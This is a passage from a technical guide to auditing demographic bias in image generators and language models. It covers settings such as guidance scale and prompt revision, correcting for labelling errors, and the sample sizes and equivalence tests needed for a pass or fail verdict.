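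The strength of guidance, or guidance scale, has the best-documented effect of any setting on who appears in the output of many image generators. Roos and colleagues also varied it. In an idealised version of the mathematics, the generator weights each possible picture by how well it matches the prompt, raised to the power of the scale. Suppose that it would show men and women equally often without a prompt, but that pictures of men match "engineer" 1.5 times as well. Then 60% of the engineers would be men at a scale of 1, and 84% at a scale of 4.

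Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured the effect for 33 occupations at five scales. For FLUX.2, an openly available generator, the share of women in an occupation differed by an average of 15.9 points between the highest and lowest of the five results. Some of that difference is due to chance, since five samples would never agree exactly. Kim and colleagues also tested two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that earlier researchers' methods had made more balanced at its default scale of 7.5. Across scales from 2.5 to 12.5, the share of women still varied by 13.2 points in one version and 19.3 in the other, which auditors who tested only the default would miss.

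If users can change the guidance scale, the audit should cover the range they use. In *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) judge a generator by its largest departure from the reference at any scale they test. They set a tolerance of 10 points on a score for how masculine the person looks. For a lawyer prompt, Kim and colleagues' correction, StayFair, roughly halved Stable Diffusion 1.5's gap, but the gap exceeded the tolerance with or without the correction. To save time, Rahman and colleagues estimated these gaps with a small model that predicts the scores without generating images. In 18 of 24 checks, its predictions differed from real results by no more than sampling error would explain. That is accurate enough to find settings worth testing, but a final verdict should use real images.

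Auditors should also record the exact model version and the date, because the mix of people in the output can change from one version to the next, as it did in Gupta and Brown's audit. A company can change an online service without renaming the service, and then nobody can repeat the original audit.

### Prompt language

The language of a prompt can affect bias even when the request stays the same. TU Darmstadt's *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes* summarises a study in which gender bias rose substantially when researchers switched from French to Spanish prompts. The two languages distinguish male and female job titles in the same way, so grammar doesn't explain the difference.

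Lyu and colleagues tested six image generators and found that the prompt's language had much less effect on the cultural values a picture conveys, such as whether a teacher appears as an authority or a partner. Switching from English to Chinese didn't reverse the prevailing value on any of the six dimensions they measured. Setting the scene in China changed the results more, though it mainly strengthened or weakened the prevailing value rather than reversing it. An English-only audit could therefore be adequate for one attribute and misleading for another, and auditors can only find out by testing a sample of prompts in the other languages.

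### Prompt revision

Many commercial systems rewrite the user's prompt before generating the image. This is called prompt revision, and users often can't see it or turn it off. For example, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 expanded a request for an opposition politician in Australia into a description that included the Sydney Opera House and a koala. It turned "a family" into a family with an East Asian mother and a white father. Revision can add stereotypes or diversity, and auditors who test only the image model will miss both.

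Urman and colleagues studied this step in DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. They submitted each of their 280 prompts once in English with no place named, and once for each of 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. This made 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. Native speakers checked the translations.

The first measure was how much naming a place changed the revised prompt. A language model turned each revised prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers then calculated:

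markedness = 1 − cos(baseline, version with a place)

The cosine is 1 when two texts match in meaning, so a score of 0 means no change. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. Finnish prompts about Finland scored up to 0.47, and Middle Eastern and North African places also scored high. Some change is desirable, since a living room in Egypt may well differ from one in Canada. The scores therefore show that the systems treat the United States as the default, but not that the changes are wrong.

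The second measure, flattening, averaged two fractions, the share of the vocabulary added for a place that was distinctive to it and the share of the 280 prompts that received at least one of its ten most distinctive words. Switzerland and Finland scored highest. Their ten words, which included "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", appeared in between 77% and 96% of prompts, whatever the topic. Other places' distinctive words appeared in fewer prompts but were just as familiar, such as "pyramid" and "sphinx" for Egypt and "sombrero" and "mariachi" for Mexico.

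The researchers tested whether the revised text causes stereotyped pictures by giving both the original and the revised prompts to two image models that don't revise prompts. They used GPT-Image's revisions of the English prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. Another model described the pictures. For the United Kingdom, the word "union", as in the Union Jack, appeared in 12% of the descriptions of the first model's pictures with the original prompts and 40% with the revised ones. For the second model, it rose from 2% to 18%. For Australia, "desert" rose from 0% to 14% for the first model. India was a partial exception, because the image models produced bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts.

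This is strong evidence that revision can put stereotypes into pictures, since each comparison kept the image model and its settings the same. It doesn't show how much of the stereotyping in GPT-Image's pictures comes from revision, because the test used other image models. The researchers also chose a small revision model for GPT-Image to save money, so its rewriting may differ from what users of OpenAI's app get. The main analysis used one image per prompt, which suits averages over 280 prompts but can't show how much the results for a single prompt vary.

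Urman and colleagues conclude that auditors should test the system as deployed. They argue that correcting only the image model may achieve little, because a model that follows its instructions faithfully will draw whatever stereotype the revised prompt contains. The same problem can arise in openly available generators that contain a language model. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that the language model's built-in instructions can introduce demographic assumptions before the image is made.

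Testing the deployed system shows what users see, but auditors who also want to know the cause need the revised prompts. These have become harder to get. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's system, but around March 2026 the system stopped returning revised prompts. Where revised prompts are available, auditors should save every one and let the system revise the original prompt separately for each image, because images made from a single revision would share any details it added.

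An audit's results should include the number of refusals for each group of prompts, because refusals are also part of how the deployed system behaves. DALL·E 3 refused 72% of the politics prompts in Chinese about China and 50% of those in Russian about Russia, compared with less than 17% for the English-speaking countries. Imagen refused none. An audit of DALL·E 3 that counted only finished pictures would leave out most of the Chinese politics prompts.

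### Photos, storyboards and comics

Nearly all the audits described so far used single pictures. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) requested the same scenes as photos, storyboards and four-panel comics. Their 70 English and 70 Korean prompts each described two people without specifying which of them did what. In one, a grandfather and grandson try to book a taxi with an app and one of them struggles. The researchers labelled a picture "biased" if the person who fit the stereotype struggled, "counter-biased" if the other one did, and "neutral" if the picture didn't make clear who struggled.

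They report that four commercial models produced biased outputs in 25.9% of photos, with 9.6 points more in storyboards and 18.2 points more in comics. They conclude that comics in particular amplify stereotypes. But the neutral outputs fell sharply as well, as simple averages of their results across models and languages show:

| Format | Biased | Counter-biased | Neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
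| Photo | 26% | 11% | 62% |
| Storyboard | 37% | 25% | 38% |
| Comic | 44% | 37% | 18% |

Comics had more biased outputs than photos, but the increase in counter-biased outputs was even greater. Among the pictures that showed who did what, about 70% of photos and 54% of comics matched the stereotype. A comic has to tell a story, so it usually shows who struggled, while a photo may not. The figures support the claim that users will see more stereotyped scenes in comics, but not that the models favor the stereotype more strongly when drawing comics.

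The stories also differed in ways that these labels don't capture. A truck driver who failed at a task looked confused or incompetent, whereas an optometrist who failed was shown as too busy. A blind person depended on others for practical help with everyday tasks, while a female nurse depended emotionally on a man. These are individual examples rather than counts, but a portrait-style photo could hardly show such differences. If people use a generator to make comics or picture books, its prompt population has to include prompts for those uses.

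## Labelling the outputs and correcting for labelling errors

The auditors in the worked audit now have 10,000 images of people at work and need to know which of them show women. Labelling errors can shift the result by more than sampling error does, and generating more images doesn't reduce that shift.

### What a label means

A person in a generated picture has no gender identity or ancestry, so a label can only record how that person looks to someone. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* therefore reports only "perceived" gender and race. In an audit, the true share of a group is then the share that careful human labellers would report, and a labelling error is a label that differs from theirs.

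Human labellers need an option for unclear cases. For the videos in that study, three people each decided whether they could see a recognisable person, then gave the perceived gender and race or chose "Other" or "Can't answer". The majority answer became the label. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), four people labelled images independently, with "ambiguous" as a third option for gender, and then discussed their disagreements.

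Researchers usually measure agreement between labellers with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between labellers and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance. If two people each called 90% of the pictures men at random, they would agree on 82% of them, so 90% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.44. The four labellers in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* had a kappa of 0.82 for gender and 0.74 for race. Two members of Mucher and colleagues' team labelled the race of people in 300 images, with a kappa of 0.79. The Google model that labelled the full set had an average kappa of 0.72 with them. For the Hispanic category alone, agreement among all three was 0.46.

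### How accurate the software is

Most large audits use software to label pictures. Auditors can use attribute classifiers trained on photographs of faces, such as FairFace and DeepFace. They can also use CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to compare each picture with "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman". Another option is to ask a vision-language model about each picture. Language models can label stories, and the StereoTales audit uses three of them to extract its labels.

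Recent tests on generated faces report high accuracy for gender, slightly lower accuracy for race and much lower accuracy for age. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested labellers on faces whose race and gender the researchers had specified. FairFace labelled gender correctly 99.7% of the time and race 95.7%. CLIP did about as well, but DeepFace was less accurate, at 92.7% for gender and 87.7% for race. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) gives FairFace's accuracy as 97% for gender, 90% for race and 73% for age. *BiasIG* (2026) tested vision-language models on 1,000 generated images labelled by ten trained people and found them weak on age too. Further training on about 195,000 face images raised one model's average accuracy for sex, race and age to 97.9%.

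Labels that require more interpretation are less reliable. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), people's ratings of generated images correlated at 0.84 with those of two vision-language models for race, gender, profession and age, but at only 0.51 and 0.60 for the remaining categories.

Accuracy in a real audit is probably lower than these tests suggest, because a prompt that names a gender tends to produce an easy face. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, used 100 prompts that didn't mention gender. Two people labelled the resulting 6,000 images from three generators. In 12.5% of the images they couldn't determine a gender, for example because the picture showed several people or no face. The researchers then tested seven software labellers, and all seven mislabelled women more often than men. The last column below shows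 the share of women that five of them would report if exactly half of the people were women:

| Labeller | Women it labels correctly | Men it labels correctly | Reported share of women when the true share is 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 90.2% | 97.5% | 46% |
| BLIP-2 | 88.3% | 98.8% | 45% |
| FairFace | 88.3% | 98.7% | 45% |
| MiVOLO | 81.4% | 98.8% | 41% |
| Face++ | 77.1% | 98.1% | 39% |

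Labelling with Face++ would make a balanced generator appear clearly biased against women. Face++'s overall accuracy of 91.6% does not reflect this problem because most of the test images showed men.

A labeller can also distort the result by discarding images. One version of CLIP kept an image only if its confidence in the label was at least 90%. It labelled about 98% of those images correctly, but it discarded about 81% of the clear images and overstated one generator's skew by 27%. This made the least skewed of the three generators look like the second most skewed. The small-sample inflation described earlier is probably part of the reason, since only about four of the 20 images per prompt were left.

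Auditors should therefore check their labeller on a large enough sample of their own images. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace to label 8,100 images, and one of them checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 48. The 95% interval for that agreement runs from 87% to 99%, and only about a dozen of the 50 images would have shown women. They acknowledge that this check was limited. Their main finding of 76.4% men is still reliable, because DeepFace would have to mislabel more than half of all women to produce it from a balanced generator. Labelling errors could, however, account for differences of a percentage point or two between models.

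### Correcting for known error rates

If auditors know how often a labeller is wrong, they can work backwards to the true share. Call the labeller's accuracy on women its sensitivity and its accuracy on men its specificity. The images it labels as women are the women it gets right plus the men it gets wrong:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

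true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 and long used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the same problem in language models that grade other models' answers.

If the labeller in the worked audit reports 40% women and has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, the corrected share is (0.40 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.85, or 35.3%. As a check, in a sample of 3,529 women and 6,471 men, the labeller would correctly label 3,353 of the women and wrongly label 647 of the men as women, for a total of 4,000, or 40% of the sample.

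With these error rates, an occupation with no women would appear to be 10% women, and one with only women would appear to be 95% women. The measured difference in the share of women between any two occupations would be 15% smaller than the true difference. A labeller with the same error rates for every occupation therefore makes occupations look more alike than they are.

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) shows how much labelling errors can distort an audit. According to human labellers, 64.2% of the faces from one generator were women. A classifier with 86% average accuracy put the share at 53.2%, which looks nearly balanced. Correcting for the classifier's errors raised the estimate to 63.6%. Even a classifier with 97% accuracy gave 61.0%, an error larger than some improvements that earlier papers had reported for their debiasing methods.

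The formula works badly for rare attributes. If the labeller in the worked audit reported 5% women among the plumbers, the corrected share would be about −6%, which is impossible. The formula also fails when the labeller misses a rare attribute completely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which a language model flagged no defects, although people confirmed 23. The corrected figure was zero or less, because the formula scales up the labeller's count, which was zero.

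Error rates are also estimates. If the auditors knew them exactly, the 35.3% would have a margin of error of 1.1 points, assuming the images are independent. If they estimated them from 500 randomly chosen images that people had also labelled, the margin would be about 3.1 points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula.

### When error rates differ between occupations

The correction assumes that the labeller makes errors at the same rate in every group that the auditors compare. A labeller that uses clothes and setting to guess gender might correctly identify 70% of the women and 99% of the men among plumbers, but 99% of the women and 80% of the men among nurses. If half the generated images of each occupation show women, it will label 35.5% of the plumbers and 59.5% of the nurses as women, making the generator appear to stereotype these occupations when it doesn't.

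Correcting both figures with the labeller's average sensitivity (0.845) and average specificity (0.895) gives shares of 33.8% and 66.2%. The average of the two occupations is now exactly right, but the false gap between them has grown from 24 points to 32.

Uneven errors can also hide a bias. If women were 40% of the firefighters and 30% of the lawyers, but the labeller mistook a quarter of the women firefighters for men because of their helmets, the labels would show 30% women in both groups.

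There is good evidence that vision-language models make errors of this kind when a picture is unclear. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, generated pictures of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations. A person checked each picture and discarded any that revealed a gender. The researchers then asked four small, openly available models to describe what the worker was doing. Three almost never mentioned a gender. But when told to guess male or female in one word, the models called every firefighter male, along with 88–97% of the hairdressers, depending on the model. Makeup artists were the only occupation that all four models mostly called female.

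Suppose that the face is hidden in 20 of the 100 hairdresser images in the worked audit, and the other 80 all show women. A labeller that must choose between "man" and "woman" would label about 18 of those 20 as men, making the generator look less stereotyped than it is. Allowing "can't tell" as an answer would remove much of this error. Marin-Llobet and colleagues note that the labelling models are accurate when gender is clearly visible.

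Clothing may cause similar problems. In one of the four models, a pink hat roughly halved the internal signal associating a construction worker with men. The researchers measured this signal, not the final label, but auditors who compare workers with and without pink hats should have people check the labels in both groups.

Errors in Mucher and colleagues' race labels were also systematic. The Google model tended to label people as Hispanic when the human checkers saw them as white. Correcting this error would raise the number of people counted as white, so their finding that Imagen produced too many white people would still hold.

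The same problem affects comparisons between generators if one generator's pictures are harder to label. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the formula divides any mismatch in error rates by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so a poor labeller magnifies the mismatch. In a test on biology questions, using the same correction for two language models ranked the weaker above the stronger with high confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating the error rates separately for each model before using a shared correction.

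### Prediction-powered inference

Auditors can avoid assumptions about error rates by measuring the labeller's average error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for this. Software labels every image, people label a random subset, and the auditors subtract the average difference between the two sets of labels:

estimate = software's share − (software's share in the subset − people's share in the subset)

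In the worked audit, the software labels all 10,000 images and people label 500 of them. Suppose that the software reports 40% women among the other 9,500 images, and that its share in the subset is 4.7 points higher than the people's. The estimate is 40 − 4.7 = 35.3%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance. With n images labelled only by software and m labelled by both:

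variance = p(1 − p)/n + [ (1 − θ)(1 − specificity) + θ(1 − sensitivity) − (θ − p)² ] / m

Here p is the software's share and θ is the true share. The first term reflects uncertainty from sampling images, and the second reflects uncertainty about the software's average error. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, the terms are 0.000025 and 0.000160, which give a standard error of 1.36 points and a 95% margin of 2.7 points.

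| Method, with 500 human labels | Estimate | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | 35.3% | 4.2 points |
| Error-rate formula | 35.3% | 3.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35.3% | 2.7 points |

Without the software, people would have to label about 1,230 images to get the same precision. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 human labels, so a million more software labels would barely help. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that weights the software's labels, so that auditors can rely on them less when they are poor. The best weight here is about 0.77, which would reduce the margin to 2.5 points.

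These margins are calculated as if the images were independent. For a claim about occupations in general, the auditors must also include the variation between prompts. With the r of 0.2 used earlier, the margin would then be about 5 points.

Prediction-powered inference gives the right overall average even if the software labels nurses much less accurately than plumbers, because the random subset contains both in proportion. It can't correct the figure for each occupation, because 500 images spread over 100 occupations is about five each. For an occupation that matters, people should label all 100 of its images.

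The human-labelled subset also has to be random. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the labelled examples differ from the rest, for instance because they contain more women. The error-rate formula still works in that case, as long as the error rates stay the same. The formula is therefore better for auditors who have to rely on someone else's accuracy check, but prediction-powered inference is generally better for those who can label their own images.

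### Characters who are neither male nor female

Some outputs fit neither gender category, and auditors have to decide whether to count them. A picture without a visible face usually counts as a missing label, because it isn't evidence of either gender. A story that calls an animal "it" is different, because the model wrote about the animal without giving it a gender.

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, studied such stories at the University of Washington. They had six language models continue a line in which an animal says "I must go to the river" and arrives there. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination and the temperature, and collected 23,800 stories. Software identified the pronouns that referred to the animal. The researchers counted "she" as feminine, "he" as masculine, and "it" or "they" as neutral, with a fourth category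 for stories that only repeated the animal's name.

UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (August 2026) reported that 57% of characters were neutral or ungendered, 41% were male and 2% were female. The last column below leaves out the neutral and ungendered characters. For the survey, which was done earlier, 1,327 people completed nearly the same line.

| | Female | Male | Neutral or no pronoun | Female share of gendered characters |
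| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% | 10% |
| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% | 3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% | 1% |
| All six models | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% | 5% |
| Human survey | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% | 25% |

Claude has the largest female share of all stories, but among characters given a gender, OLMo has by far the largest female share, close to that of the human writers. Both figures are correct, but a parent who wants to know how often a child will meet a heroine needs the share of all stories, while an auditor testing whether a model favours males when it assigns a gender needs the share of gendered characters. Auditors should choose the denominator before they see the data and state it in their claim.

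The comparison with people also depends on the denominator. Finkley and colleagues write that the models were six times less likely than people to create a female character. But the survey of people asked only about the river, and 2.8% of the characters in the models' river stories were female, which makes the ratio about five. The ratio is about three if we count only the gendered characters in those stories. On any of these measures, female characters are much rarer in the models' stories than in people's.

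The researchers suspect that AI companies encourage neutral wording to avoid gender bias, and that this has displaced female characters in particular. The data fit that explanation but can't confirm it. English speakers also commonly call an animal "it", and people avoided specifying a gender in nearly half of their own stories.

Labelling errors matter more here than in most audits because female characters are so rare. The researchers checked 50 stories from each category by hand. Ten of the 50 labelled feminine were really neutral or ungendered, so the 513 stories the software counted as feminine may include only about 410 with female characters. All 50 masculine labels were right, but that result is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%, or more than 500 of the 9,673 stories with that label. If all of those mislabelled stories had female characters, the female share would roughly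 double but still be under 5% of all stories. To estimate the share more precisely, the researchers could read all 513 feminine stories and check several hundred more of the masculine ones.

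## Sample size and the verdict for one comparison

Once the auditors have reliable labels, they can compare an attribute's share of one prompt's images with the reference share. The judge prompt from the worked audit, for example, has 100 correctly labelled images and a reference of 50% men. All the images come from the same prompt, so there is no design effect.

### Testing a share against its reference

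The standard test measures how many standard errors separate the observed share from the reference:

z = (observed share − reference) / √( reference × (1 − reference) / n )

At the 5% level, auditors reject the reference if z is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96. If 58 of the 100 judges are men, z is 0.08/0.05 = 1.6, so the auditors can't reject the 50% reference. A balanced generator would produce a split at least this uneven about 13% of the time.

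The test approximates the count with a normal curve, which works badly when the reference is close to 0 or 100%. *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, suggests using the test only if n × reference and n × (1 − reference) are both at least 5. That requires at least 50 images for a reference of 10% and 500 for a reference of 1%.

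### The Wilson interval

The Wilson interval contains every reference that this test would not reject, so it is more informative than the result for one reference. With p as the observed share and z as 1.96 for a 95% interval, it runs between:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

If 58 of 100 judges in a sample of a generator's output are men, the 95% confidence interval for the share of men runs from 48% to 67%. That range includes both 50% and 66%, the share of men among US judges, so the auditors can't tell whether the generator is balanced or mirrors the profession.

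The centre of the interval is slightly closer to 50% than the observed share, as if the auditors had added two men and two women to the sample. This keeps the interval from having zero width when all the judges in the sample are men.

Simulations support using the Wilson interval at these sample sizes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* reports simulations with true shares drawn evenly from 0 to 1. With 100 data points, the simple 95% interval contained the true share only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval did well, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all shares as equally likely. For 58 men out of 100, the Bayesian interval is also about 48% to 67%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends Wilson for yes-or-no data with fewer than 100 items. It advises against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data,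 because bootstrap intervals were usually too narrow at that size.

### How many images a test needs

To plan a test, auditors choose the smallest departure they want to detect and the power they want. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a formula, which for a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power is:

n = [ ( 1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ) / δ ]²

Here p₀ is the reference, p₁ is the true share that the test should detect, and δ is the difference between them. The table applies the formula to a reference of 50%.

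| Departure from 50% | Images for 80% power | Chance that 100 images miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 points | 47 | 1% |
| 15 points | 85 | 14% |
| 10 points | 194 | 48% |
| 8 points | 305 | 64% |
| 5 points | 783 | 83% |
| 2 points | 4,904 | 93% |

If the true share of men is 58%, or almost seven men for every five women, an audit of 100 images would miss the imbalance about 64% of the time. The rule used earlier, which rejects 50% only when at least 61 images show men or at least 61 show women, is slightly stricter than the normal curve implies and would miss it 69% of the time. NIST also gives a correction for whole-number counts that adds 1/δ to the sample size, raising it from 194 to 204 for a 10-point departure and from 783 to 803 for a 5-point departure.

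The worked audit has 80% power only for departures of about 14 points or more in a single occupation. Detecting a 5-point departure in each of the 100 occupations would take 78,300 images instead of 10,000, even before any correction for making 100 comparisons.

Some audits use far fewer images per prompt. *IMPLICIT-Bench* recommends at least three seeds, because results from one seed correlated with those from another at only 0.62, while averages over three seeds had a reliability of 0.83. Three seeds may be enough to compare generators across a large set of prompts, but they are too few for a verdict on one prompt, since a balanced generator produces three people of the same gender a quarter of the time.

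All these figures assume correct labels. If a labeller recognises 95% of women and 90% of men, as in the earlier example, it would report 52.5% women for a perfectly balanced generator, and a test on 1,000 images would raise a false alarm about 35% of the time instead of 5%. A larger sample raises the false alarm rate further, because the test gets better at detecting the labeller's error. Arawjo found that higher agreement between people and a language model (measured by kappa) reduced false alarms for yes-or-no data but didn't eliminate them, and concluded that researchers should always correct the labels before testing.

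### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the true share of men is 58%, so the generator should fail. An audit with 100 images will still find "no significant difference" from 50% about 64% of the time, and one with 20 images will do so about 90% of the time. If this result counted as a pass, a company could make a pass more likely by testing fewer images.

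Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, says that around half of research papers wrongly report a non-significant result as showing no effect. A significance test assumes there is no effect and calculates how surprising the data would then be, so it can't also show that the assumption is true. *Replication of null results* points out that even a well-planned study with 80% power will miss a real effect of the expected size 20% of the time.

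In an example from NIST, a factory that used to produce at most 10% defective wafers introduces a new process, and 26 of the first 200 wafers (13%) are defective. The z statistic is only 1.41, below the 1.645 needed for significance in a one-sided test. NIST concludes that the new process may well be worse but that the factory needs more evidence. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 9% to 18%, so the data fit both an unchanged defect rate and one that has nearly doubled.

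With a very large sample, the same test can fail an acceptable generator. If the true share of men is 52%, well within the tolerance, a test on 10,000 images will reject the hypothesis of a 50% share about 98% of the time. Huang and Hooker (2026) found a similar difference between significance and effect size in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, which audited premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois to test whether the insurers' rating factors acted as proxies for race. All 34 results were statistically significant, but only 16 also exceeded the paper's threshold for a substantial effect.

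### Reversing the burden of proof

In an equivalence test, auditors start by assuming that the bias is at least as large as the tolerance, and pass the generator only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the most common version, two one-sided tests. With a reference of 50% and a tolerance of 5 points, the auditors test the claim that the true share is 45% or less and the claim that it is 55% or more. If they reject both, they conclude that the true share is between 45% and 55%.

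Suppose 510 of 1,000 judges are men. The auditors can reject both claims, with p-values below 0.001 for the lower limit and about 0.006 for the upper, so the generator passes. With 530 men, the p-value for the upper limit is about 0.10 and the generator doesn't pass. A conventional test wouldn't find a significant difference from 50% in either sample.

Auditors can get the same answer by checking whether a 90% confidence interval fits inside the tolerance. They use 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests has a 5% error rate, which leaves 5% outside the interval on each side. Significance and equivalence can occur in any combination, as these samples show:

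| Men in the sample | 90% Wilson interval | Significantly different from 50%? | Shown to be within 5 points? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 of 100 | 47–63% | No | No |
| 510 of 1,000 | 48–54% | No | Yes |
| 560 of 1,000 | 53–59% | Yes | No |
| 5,200 of 10,000 | 51–53% | Yes | Yes |

Auditors who treated "not significant" as a pass would pass the generator on the sample of 100 and fail it on the sample of 10,000, although the larger sample is much better evidence that the generator is within the tolerance.

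Huang and Hooker favour equivalence testing for audits because it makes the firm prove compliance instead of making the regulator prove a violation, so a small sample no longer helps the firm. By Lakens' formula, a perfectly balanced generator needs about 857 images for an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point tolerance, slightly more than the 783 needed to detect a departure of that size. A generator with a true share of 52% needs about 1,700, because it is only 3 points from the 55% limit.

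The result depends heavily on the tolerance. When researchers have no practical or theoretical basis for choosing one, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That would be a bad rule for a bias audit, because an auditor with fewer images would apply a more lenient standard. With 100 images and 80% power, the rule would give a tolerance of nearly 15 points.

Leaving the burden of proof on the auditor is also defensible. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) propose violation certification, which assumes that a disparity is within the tolerance and declares a violation only if the disparity's lower confidence bound exceeds the tolerance. For 560 men out of 1,000, the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 53.4%, so an auditor could certify that the generator favours men, but not that it does so by more than 5 points. When the true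 disparity is exactly at the tolerance, this rule wrongly declares a violation about 5% of the time in large samples, and the error rate falls towards zero for disparities inside the tolerance.

However, certification often misses violations just beyond the limit. Tang and colleagues therefore propose separate tests for screening, which catch more violations but raise more false alarms. A developer checking a generator before release might reasonably prefer screening, because a false alarm mostly leads to a second look. A regulator about to impose a fine has more reason to certify the violation first.

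### Supported, violated or inconclusive

The audit of guidance scales by Rahman and colleagues requires evidence for both a pass and a failure. They calculate a confidence interval for the gap between the generator's result and the reference, and compare it with the tolerance:

- Supported: the whole interval is within the tolerance.
- Violated: the whole interval is beyond the tolerance.
- Inconclusive: the interval includes values on both sides of the limit.

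Huang and Hooker use a similar rule with the verdicts Pass, Fail and Insufficient Information. If we apply the rule to the four samples in the last table, the samples with 510 and 5,200 men support a finding that the generator is within the tolerance, and the other two are inconclusive. The sample with 560 men is inconclusive even though its measured gap of 6 points exceeds the tolerance. With 600 men out of 1,000, the interval would run from 57% to 63%, and the verdict would be a violation.

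Rahman and colleagues calculate the interval differently. They add and subtract this margin from the largest measured gap:

margin = √( log(2K/α) / 2N )

K is the number of settings tested, N is the number of images for each setting, α is the allowed error rate, and the logarithm is natural. For one setting, 100 images and an α of 0.05, the margin is √(3.69/200) = 0.136, or 13.6 points. An audit of this size can't show that a generator is within a 5-point tolerance, even if exactly half the people in the images are men. That would take at least 738 images, and more if the measured gap isn't zero.

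It is also hard to find a violation with so few images. The measured gap has to exceed 18.6 points, so at least 69 of the 100 people must have the same gender. If the true share of men were 70%, this would happen only about 63% of the time, compared with 98% for the ordinary test against 50%. The difference comes partly from the wider margin and partly from having to show that the gap exceeds 5 points rather than zero.

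The 95% Wilson interval has a margin of 9.6 points for 50 men out of 100, and it can support a 5-point tolerance with 381 images. Rahman and colleagues' margin is wider because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. The inequality holds at every sample size and for any independent values between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for the least favourable case. The margin is also wider than necessary. With 100 images from a balanced generator, the interval should miss the true share at most 5% of the time, but it misses only about 0.7% of the time. Unlike Wilson's margin, it also doesn't shrink when nearly all the people have the same gender.

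The wider margin's guarantee doesn't depend on a normal approximation. The margin also works for scores, whereas the Wilson interval applies only to counts of yes-or-no labels. Rahman and colleagues need a margin that works for scores because they use CLIP to rate how masculine each person looks on a scale from 0 to 1. An average score of 0.5 could mean equal numbers of men and women, or only people whose gender is hard to tell.

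The formula covers several settings at once, and adding settings widens the margin only a little. With 100 images per guidance scale, the margin rises from 13.6 points for one scale to 17.0 for eight. But auditors who need a verdict on only one yes-or-no attribute at one setting can use far fewer images with a Wilson interval. To have an 80% chance of supporting a 5-point tolerance for a perfectly balanced generator, they would need about 1,050 images with a 95% Wilson interval, compared with 1,600 with the Hoeffding margin.

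### A cheaper substitute for generating images

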